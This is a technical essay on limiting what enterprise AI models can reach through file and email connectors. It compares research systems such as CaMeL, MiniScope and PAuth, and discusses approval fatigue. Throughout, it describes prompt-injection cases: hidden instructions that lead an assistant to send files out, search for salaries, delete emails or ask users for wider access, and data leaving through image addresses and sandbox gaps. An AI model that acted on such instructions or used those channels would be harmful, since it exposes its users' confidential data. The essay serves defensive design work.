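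Even the full system leaked a little. In four trials, the assistant worked out a protected email address from a person's name and the company's usual format. In another, it filtered records by a hidden email field and reported how many matched, which revealed parts of the addresses, much as repeated searches could reveal which office was due to close. Each query was allowed, but together they revealed information the policy was supposed to hide. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and identified limiting what an assistant can gather over many calls as one of the main unsolved problems.

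### Links that lead outside the set

Documents often link to other documents, so an assistant may still reach files it can't search by following links. Suppose the connector can search only the 83 files on Mara's two marketing sites but will open any link she has the right to open. If each file links to four new ones, the first step reaches 332 more files and the second another 1,328. A third step would reach 5,312, more than all the files she can read. Real links overlap and tend to stay within one project, so the true number would be much lower, but two or three steps could easily lead to a budget or a personnel plan.

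In the formula, the links enlarge *K*. A selected-resource grant prevents this, and so does a connector that opens only links Mara has typed or picked, but a discovery limit alone does not.

### Open channels to the outside

An assistant that is allowed to read only a small set of data can still leak all of it if it can send data out. The danger comes from combining private data, text from strangers and a way to communicate externally. Parkinson and colleagues, in their account of the GitHub case, stress that the risk lies in having all three together rather than in any single call. For example, reading the marketing plan and answering a supplier's email are each harmless alone, but an assistant that does both in one conversation can put the plan in its reply.

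Removing the tool that sends email doesn't necessarily stop data from leaking. A company that relies on closing every channel has to identify the less obvious ones too. In the Copilot attacks, data left through an image address, a saved file and a search engine. AIAIAI.FYI notes that in the ReLeak case, a documented block on outgoing traffic from Copilot's sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs code, failed.

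Parkinson and colleagues propose that once an assistant has handled both untrusted text and sensitive data in a conversation, the software should block every channel it could use to send data out until the user starts a new conversation. Removing the assistant's access to the sensitive file doesn't lift the block, because the file's text is still in the context. The proposal has no test results yet.

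### Controlling where data may flow

Instead of limiting access, two research systems, CaMeL and FIDES, let the assistant read widely and then restrict where the data may go. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that the assistant first writes a short program for the task, which ordinary security software can analyse before anything runs.

Suppose Mara asks the assistant to summarise the marketing plan and send the summary to her colleague Leah. The program finds the plan, reads it, summarises it, and sends the summary to Leah. Mara's request fixes the recipient before the assistant reads the plan, so a line hidden in the plan can distort the summary but can't change who receives it.

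FIDES also labels data and keeps track of the labels as the assistant works. If a salary file is labeled "confidential", a summary of it gets the same label, and the tool that emails outsiders can't be used to send it. Shi and colleagues point out that someone has to label the data sources beforehand. A company that can't keep its sharing permissions correct may not manage labels any better.

The approach can also make an assistant less capable. Betser and colleagues report that few attacks on CaMeL succeeded in AgentDojo, but that it completed very few tasks. They were promoting a competing system and took CaMeL's figures from other papers that used different models, so the comparison is rough.

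Checking only the final answer is a much simpler form of flow control. When Millstone and colleagues had a second model review the assistant's messages, 58.6% of trials still failed. The comparison favours their own system, because they count a trial as failed once protected data enters the context, which reviewing the answer can't prevent. Data entering the context isn't by itself a leak for someone who cares only about what leaves the company. But reviewing messages also can't undo a change the assistant has already made or recover data that left through a tool call.

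Limits on access and control of outward flow cover different problems:

| What goes wrong | Limits on listing and search alone | Control of outward flow alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mara comes across the redundancy draft | Prevent it if the draft is outside the permitted set | No effect, because she has the right to read it |
| A hidden instruction sends files to an outsider | Cap the loss if the assistant can't open other files by link | Prevents it on the channels it covers |
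| The assistant quotes the unannounced price in an email to a supplier | No effect if the price is in a permitted file | Prevents it if the price has the right label |
| A hidden instruction makes Mara's summary misleading | Prevent it if the text is outside the permitted set | No effect, because nothing leaves |
| A thief uses the connector's token without the assistant | A selected-resource grant caps the loss, but a filter in the connector doesn't | No effect |

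Christodorescu and colleagues examined 11 attacks on AI assistants and recorded which security principles each one violated, which gives some idea of how often each remedy would matter. Most of the attacks involved a failure to control the flow of information, and fewer than half involved a failure of least privilege. An attack on Copilot that stole data involved both. The researchers chose the cases to show a variety of weaknesses, and several concern assistants for programmers, so the proportions may differ for connectors to company files.

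## What the limits cost users, and how access can be widened during a task

A connector that searches only two marketing sites works well when Mara asks for a summary of the marketing plan, but badly when she asks, "What have we promised this client?" Those promises may be spread across the contract, a sales email, a Slack channel, call notes and a support reply. The administrator who set the limit could hardly have foreseen that all five would matter, and Mara didn't know it either when she asked.

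### Known items and open questions

The marketing plan is a known item, because Mara believes it exists and would recognise it. If the assistant can't find it, she can paste a link or confirm the file in a picker. The question about promises is open-ended, and she wants the assistant to work out which documents matter, so she can't make up for the limit by pointing to them.

Open questions also tend to need more items, and the limit may leave out any of them. Suppose the permitted set holds each needed item with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A task that needs *k* items then finds them all with probability 0.9ᵏ:

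| Items needed | Chance of finding them all | Coverage required for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 73% | 96.5% |
| 5 | 59% | 97.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 99.0% |

Coverage here means the probability that the permitted set contains any one item a user needs. To raise it to 99% without permitting nearly everything, a company must be able to predict what people will ask.

The independence assumption overstates how often the assistant would miss at least one file when related files are stored together. If every promise to the client were in one folder, the assistant could reach either all of them or none, and it would find everything 90% of the time, however many there were. The table's figures are closer to what would happen if the promises were spread across sales, legal and support.

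Even with five scattered items, the assistant finds 4.5 on average. That may be enough if Mara wants a general sense of how the relationship is going, but if she wants to know what the company owes the client, the assistant could miss a promise that the company then fails to keep.

Mara is also unlikely to notice the gap. She knows there is a marketing plan, so she can tell something is wrong when the assistant can't find it, but she has no reason to expect a fifth promise when it lists four. Google may add to the problem in its instructions for searching Drive, which tell the model that an empty response "means no more results". A model could easily conclude that it has seen every relevant file, even when the server has left some out, as with the 3 contracts missing from Mara's list of 44.

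One remedy is for the assistant to state where it looked, such as "I searched the marketing and sales sites, but not legal, support or email." The connector can take this list from its settings instead of from the matches it removed, so the statement reveals nothing about hidden files. It is more useful than a general warning because Mara may remember that the legal department negotiated the contract. The statement doesn't help when rules exclude single files within a site the assistant did search.

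Even known-item requests sometimes need search. Google tells the model to try a search if it requests a file's details and can't find the file. If a link is damaged and the model can't search, Mara has to find the file herself.

### What to measure

A company that limits a connector can count six kinds of cost:

| Cost | What to count |
|---|---|
| False refusals | Requests the limit blocked although the user's work called for them |
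| Missed items | Relevant files that a full search finds and the limited search doesn't |
| Extra prompts | Approvals per user per day |
| Delay | Time from request to answer, including the wait for a person |
| Administrators' work | Hours spent on grants, exceptions and complaints |
| Unapproved tools | Work files that staff put into assistants the company hasn't approved |

Missed items are the hardest to notice in ordinary use, because users don't report files they didn't know existed. To find them, a company could collect fifty real questions, run each with the full connector and with the limited one, and have someone who knows the work compare the answers. The reviewer would need permission to read everything the full search returns.

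False refusals are easier to estimate in advance. Noyan describes a system with an observe-only mode that allows every request and records any that don't fit the task. The mode is meant to detect misbehaving assistants, but its records would also show how often a limit would have blocked legitimate work.

Noyan's system combines a ceiling on permissions for each job role, a classifier that judges what the task needs, and a ban on certain combinations of permissions. So far Noyan has published a dataset for testing it, with 600 synthetic workplace requests, each labelled with the minimum permissions it needs from a list of 15. In an early version, 46 requests needed more than the role's ceiling allowed, so a connector that enforced those ceilings would have refused them. Revising both the requests and the company policy reduced the number to 3. This shows that a company can find contradictions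 in its rules before staff run into them, but how often the finished system would refuse legitimate work is still unknown.

Administrators have more work when a company divides access more finely. Glean rated the overhead of granting sites individually as very high. *Manage work agent access to Google data* describes coarser settings, with which an administrator can trust an agent with all Google Workspace services, restrict it to chosen scopes, or block it from Google data. By default, agents can request access to everything. These settings take little work, but they apply to an agent rather than a task, so Mara's assistant would have the same access for the marketing summary as for the question about promises.

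Unapproved tools can cancel the benefit of a limit. If the company's assistant can't read the client contract and Mara uploads it to a personal account with another vendor, none of the company's limits apply to that copy. After tightening a connector, a company should watch for an increase in such uploads, especially among people whose requests it has refused.

The tests of the systems described below cover computing time, prompts and legitimate tasks that the software interrupts, but not how long real employees take to answer a prompt or how many give up and use something else.

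### Google's approval prompts

A connector can start with narrow access and widen it during a task, with a person's approval. Google's Drive server does this in part. Google says the server may ask the user for approval before an assistant shares a file, moves one to the bin or accesses shared data. The server sends a form to the assistant's software, which displays it and returns the user's answer. The request doesn't depend on the model, but it does depend on the software showing the form and returning the user's actual answer.

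Some assistants can't display these forms, so Google runs the server at two addresses. The main address offers every tool and full results, while the reduced one offers only the tools and results that work without approval under the default policy.

Because access to shared data can require approval, the reduced address may leave out files that colleagues have shared with Mara. This would matter little if she asked for a plan she wrote herself, but it could ruin the answer to the question about promises, since other people wrote most of the relevant documents. An administrator comparing two assistants should check which address each one uses, or they could mistake a difference in Google's results for a difference in the assistants' quality.

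Approval prompts also complicate work that runs unattended. A company can let a software account impersonate its users, but Google still returns approval forms for sensitive calls made this way. If Mara's weekly client report runs at three in the morning, nobody is there to approve those calls. The company has to limit the job to calls that need no approval or let it wait until she arrives.

Many assistants have their own confirmation prompts. Google recommends setting these to "Always allow" for its servers at the main address, so that users don't have to approve the same action twice. But with that setting, calls Google doesn't consider sensitive run without any prompt, and these could include a search through everything Mara owns.

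### Asking for a file the user can't open

The Drive server also has a `request_access` tool, which Google's setup guide summarises as a way to request file access. It probably works like the "Request access" button in Drive, which sends the file's owner a request to share it.

If so, granting an access request changes *U*, the user's part of the formula for delegated reach, *A* ∩ *U*, while most other ways of widening access change *A*, the application's part. When Mara picks a file through the link that Arcade generates, she adds it to *A*, and her own rights stay the same. When an owner grants an access request, the file joins *U*, so Mara can also open it in her browser, and she may keep that right long after the task is finished.

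The decision also moves from Mara to the file's owner. The owner of the legal department's contract file can judge better than Mara whether she should see it, but the request arrives in her name, and the owner may not realise that an assistant started it. A hidden instruction could make the assistant request dozens of files, and a few busy owners might agree. Mara should therefore approve each request before the assistant sends it, and the owner should see which task it is for.

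### MiniScope: calculating what a plan needs

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sits between the assistant and the services. The assistant starts with no permissions, and the software calculates which ones a task requires and asks the user only for those.

1. The assistant submits a plan that lists the tool calls it expects to make.
2. MiniScope finds the smallest set of scopes that allows all of those calls.
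3. If the user hasn't yet granted one of the scopes, MiniScope asks. The user can allow it once, for the current session or always, or refuse.
4. MiniScope checks every call against the granted scopes. It adds the user's real credentials only to calls that pass, so the assistant never holds them.

Step 2 is harder than it sounds because several scopes may allow the same call. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 methods. MiniScope takes each service's documentation and counts the methods that each scope allows. It treats that count as the scope's cost, and then solves:

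minimise Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

Here *x*ᵥ is 1 if the set includes scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and the set must allow every call in the plan. On later tasks, MiniScope keeps the scopes the user has already granted and finds the addition that increases the objective least.

Zhu and colleagues tested it on the interfaces of ten real services, including Gmail, Google Drive and Slack, with requests written by a language model. The calculation and checks added 1–6% to the running time. For tasks that spanned several services, the average rose from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds. A version that asked a language model to choose the scopes took 20.50 seconds, and commercial models found the smallest set in only 70–83% of cases. The running times don't include the user's decision, which could easily take longer than everything else.

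Zhu and colleagues estimated the number of permission prompts by simulating three months of Gmail use, without real participants. They report prompts on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. A simulated user who always chose "Always allow" saw prompts only at the beginning, so the range must exclude that user. A simulated user guided by a security-minded language model saw a quarter as many prompts as under a system that asked about each method separately.

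If Mara makes 20 requests a day, that range works out to 4 to 12 prompts a day. Most would come from tasks that need something new, so open questions would again take more effort from her.

Vendors can narrow some connectors' access without taking any features away from users. Researchers examined connectors for ChatGPT and Claude and found six that requested more access than their tools could use. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allowed 50 methods, when scopes allowing 32 would have been enough. These figures are from 2025, and the vendors may have changed their connectors since.

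But MiniScope's permissions are too coarse for listing and search. Once Mara lets the assistant read Drive, it can search every file she can read, and if a hidden instruction tells it to search for "salary", it needs no further permission. The researchers acknowledge that MiniScope doesn't stop attacks that stay within a granted scope. They suggest that a later version could also check which channel or file a call refers to, but warn that asking users about each one might lead them to approve everything without reading.

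### PAuth: treating the task as the permission

A scope that lets an assistant transfer money can't limit it to transferring $100 to Bob. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that adding more scopes can't solve this, because amounts and recipients vary endlessly and often depend on what another service returns. Their system, PAuth, treats the user's description of a task as permission for exactly the calls the task requires.

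Suppose a user asks the assistant to check a Citi credit card balance and, if it is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from a Chase account.

1. The user signs the text of the task, and both banks receive it.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the text into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts the calls that the bank should expect. The model sees no outside data at this stage, so a planted instruction can't reach it.
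3. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs the figure, which prevents the assistant from altering it.
4. Chase divides the signed balance by four and accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the assistant tries to pay $301, or to pay somebody else, Chase asks the user about that specific payment.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, the benchmark used in many of the attack tests. As originally worded, 71 tasks ran without a prompt. The other 29 left out some detail that PAuth needed, so it paused to prompt the user. After the researchers added the missing details to those tasks, all 100 ran without a prompt.

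Sharma and colleagues also tried 634 calls that departed from the tasks by changing a recipient, using the wrong tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped every one and asked the user for approval. They describe these calls as blocked, but a user could still have let them through by approving the prompt, and they did not measure how often users would.

Removing so many prompts is valuable because a system that confirmed each tool call would have prompted users at least three times in 44 of the 100 tasks, and at least five times in 26 of them. Translating a task cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents on average, depending on the model.

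The rewritten tasks show what the user has to do instead. One original task told the assistant to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels", with the details in a message from Bob to Alice. The new version gave her name, her email address and two channels, so somebody had to read Bob's message first to get those details. Mara could read it herself, but then she would be doing part of the assistant's job. Otherwise, the assistant needs access to the message before PAuth has a complete task to check.

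Mara can't rewrite an open question like "What have we promised this client?" to name the relevant files, because finding them is the task. PAuth also can't predict text that a model writes. If Mara asks the assistant to send Leah a summary of the plan, her request gives the messaging service the recipient but not the wording, so under PAuth's rules the service would prompt for approval even though she requested the message.

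Every service that checks a task has to receive the task's text. A request to book a room for a meeting about redundancies would therefore reveal the meeting's subject to the calendar service, even if the assistant would otherwise have sent only a time and a place.

### Making permission part of the plan

MiniScope and PAuth check what the assistant has decided to do. Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege", which would also show the assistant the cost of extra access while it is still deciding.

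The assistant has a small set of permissions all the time, called its baseline. It can borrow more within an outer boundary that the owner sets, but each loan expires and draws on a budget that refills gradually. A loan to read lasts at most 60 minutes in the authors' example, and a loan to write at most 20. The budget falls each minute by:

cost per minute = *s* × Σ (*h* × *w*)

The weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises if the assistant keeps making requests. The multiplier *s* depends on how many of three things are present in the session: untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to change or send something outside. It is 1.5 when one is present and 3 when two are. Having all three is forbidden, however large the budget.

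Suppose the baseline for Mara's assistant is the two marketing sites, the session contains sensitive data but no untrusted text, and each site counts as one loan. Under the formula, borrowing the right to read her other ten regular sites uses 10 × 1.5 = 15 units a minute, or 150 over ten minutes. Borrowing all 118 sites outside the baseline uses 177 units a minute, or 1,770 over ten minutes. With the 600-unit budget in the paper's example, the assistant could search her regular sites by itself but would have to ask a person before searching everything.

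The assistant can therefore treat permission as a limited resource when it plans. For the question about promises, it could search the sales site first, give up that access once it has what it needs, and request access to the legal site only if a document there seems necessary. Access uses up units for as long as the assistant holds it, even when idle, so the assistant has a reason to give it up early. In the paper's example of a software repair, reading for six minutes and then adding write access for six more uses 93 units, while requesting both for 20 minutes at the start uses 240.

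The baseline can also change. If the assistant needs temporary access to the sales site in most of Mara's recent tasks, the system suggests that the owner make that access permanent. It also suggests removing permissions that nobody uses. These changes could correct a baseline that was too narrow from the start, but years of reasonable additions could also make it too wide.

Parkinson and colleagues present these figures as an illustration, with parameters chosen to make the behaviour visible. Nobody yet knows whether assistants would respond to the costs, ignore them, or save budget by doing the job badly. The earlier experiment that labelled tools with their cost and privilege suggests a moderate effect at best. Visible costs are also a risk, because a manipulated assistant could take a high cost as a sign that a site contains something worth stealing.

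### Whether a task has a single least permission

All these systems aim for the least access that will do the job, which assumes that each job has a single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) tested this assumption on the permission catalogues that Google and Microsoft publish.

*M*(*s*) is the set of operations that permission *s* allows. Permission *s* is smaller than *t* only if *M*(*s*) lies wholly inside *M*(*t*). Two permissions can both be enough for a task while each allows an operation the other doesn't, so neither is smaller. If no permission smaller than either of them is enough, the task has no single least permission.

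Reading the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, is such a task:

| Permission | Operations allowed | Operations that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 | 27 |

A company might prefer the permission on the second line if it is worried about damage, or the one on the first line if it is worried about disclosure. MiniScope's rule is based on the number of methods, so it would select `bigquery` without any warning that the alternative allows fewer changes.

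Xu generated tasks by grouping related operations in each catalogue. Depending on the type of access, 29.8% to 33.3% of the Microsoft Graph tasks had no single least permission, compared with 3.2% of the Google tasks built from complete resources. These rates describe the catalogues, since nobody observed how often real assistants attempt such tasks.

The count covers operations but not the files they can reach, so it probably understates the problem for connectors. For example, Google's `drive.readonly` covers more files than `drive.file`, but only `drive.file` allows editing.

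A permission can be minimal in this sense and still grant a lot of access. To list and create certain permission grants in Microsoft Graph, an application can use a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses for particular operations) or one that reaches 11. Both count as minimal because the smaller one allows something the larger one doesn't. Microsoft rates both at level 4 on its four-level privilege scale.

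Xu also asked six leading models to choose among permissions that were all sufficient. They chose a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one. In a separate test in which every option was minimal, models picked the one with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time when they saw only the names, and 79.9% of the time when they also saw the number of operations.

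Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access. That is good advice for an administrator who sets up a connector once. But Mara may already face a dozen prompts a day, and a choice between 286 operations and 565 would be one more to click past. A company could instead choose between the risks once, for instance by always preferring read-only access, and let the software apply that choice.

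In Xu's simulation of 23,448 tasks on Google services, starting narrow and adding permissions step by step rarely left an assistant with more than it would have requested by planning ahead. An assistant that took the narrowest suitable permission at each step ended with the smallest set for the whole task in 98.8–99.5% of cases. Xu did not run this test on Microsoft's catalogue.

### Approval fatigue

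Every method described here for widening access leaves the decision to a person when the software can't make it. People who see many prompts may stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Zhu and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues both base their arguments partly on this effect, but neither group tested it on users.

Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure is consistent with fatigue but doesn't establish it. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a user who judges every prompt correctly will approve 99.9% of them. The rate that matters is the share of harmful prompts that users approve, which can't be calculated from the overall approval rate.

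Parkinson and colleagues propose measuring this by showing people either individual prompts or grouped prompts with explanations, with injected requests among them. They would record what people decide and how long they take. A company could run a small version of this test, much as many already send staff fake phishing emails. It would occasionally have the assistant request a file unrelated to the user's task and count how often people approve.

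At 20 requests a day over 230 working days, Mara would get between 828 and 2,760 prompts a year, based on the range from the MiniScope simulation. If one of them comes from an attacker, she might miss it among hundreds or thousands of legitimate prompts that look much the same.

A user who answers twelve permission prompts a day at her desk, at ten seconds each, loses only two minutes. But if she starts a long task and goes into a meeting, a single prompt can hold it up for an hour. That gives her a strong reason to choose "Always allow", and after she does so a few times, the connector's access is no longer narrow.

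Permission for the current session is a reasonable compromise for routine reading, since Mara answers once and the access ends with the conversation. Grouping related requests also reduces interruptions. In a simulated attack by Parkinson and colleagues, the owner sees one request for 22 private repositories during a task that only called for a summary of some issues. This single request is much easier to recognise as wrong than 22 separate prompts would be.

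### When a manipulated assistant asks for more

An attacker who can't get past a limit may try to get the user to lift it. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which a user asks the assistant to answer an email about an event. MiniScope first requests read-only access to Gmail, and the user agrees. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The assistant adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope requests permission to send and delete. The user notices and refuses.

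In this example the prompt works, but it asks the user to approve two actions together, sending the reply and a deletion that comes from the attacker. Refusing also blocks the legitimate reply. Many people would see a request to answer the email, as they had asked, and agree. Asking about sending and deleting separately would make the deletion easier to notice, but would add another prompt.

PAuth has a similar weak point before the task begins. If Mara tells the assistant to send a report to the third address in her contacts file, the assistant can look up the address, rewrite the task to include it, and highlight the change for her to confirm. If someone has tampered with the file, the highlighted address will be the attacker's, and PAuth will enforce the new text once she signs it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the system relies on users to review each task carefully.

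Whoever writes the permission prompt also influences how the user responds. A manipulated assistant could say that it needs the personnel site "to check the client's contact details". Parkinson and colleagues recommend that the explanation come from facts the permission system holds, such as the user's original request, the access requested and what the session has already read. Mara could then see "What have we promised this client?" beside "Read all files on the Personnel site" and decide whether the question requires that access.

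The order of events also helps show where a request came from. If the assistant makes a request before it has read anything, the request can reflect only Mara's words and the assistant's own mistakes. After the assistant has read an email from outside, the same request could come from that email. The permission system can record that the assistant has read outside email and mark later prompts accordingly, or require approval from the site's owner as well as Mara.

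Such a rule would rarely interfere with tasks involving known items, since Mara can grant access to the file at the start. To answer the question about promises, the assistant may read the contract and find a reference to a side letter on the legal department's site. Its request for access to that site is legitimate, but it originates in a document, just as an attacker's would. Mara has never seen the side letter, so she has little information to help her decide whether to grant access.
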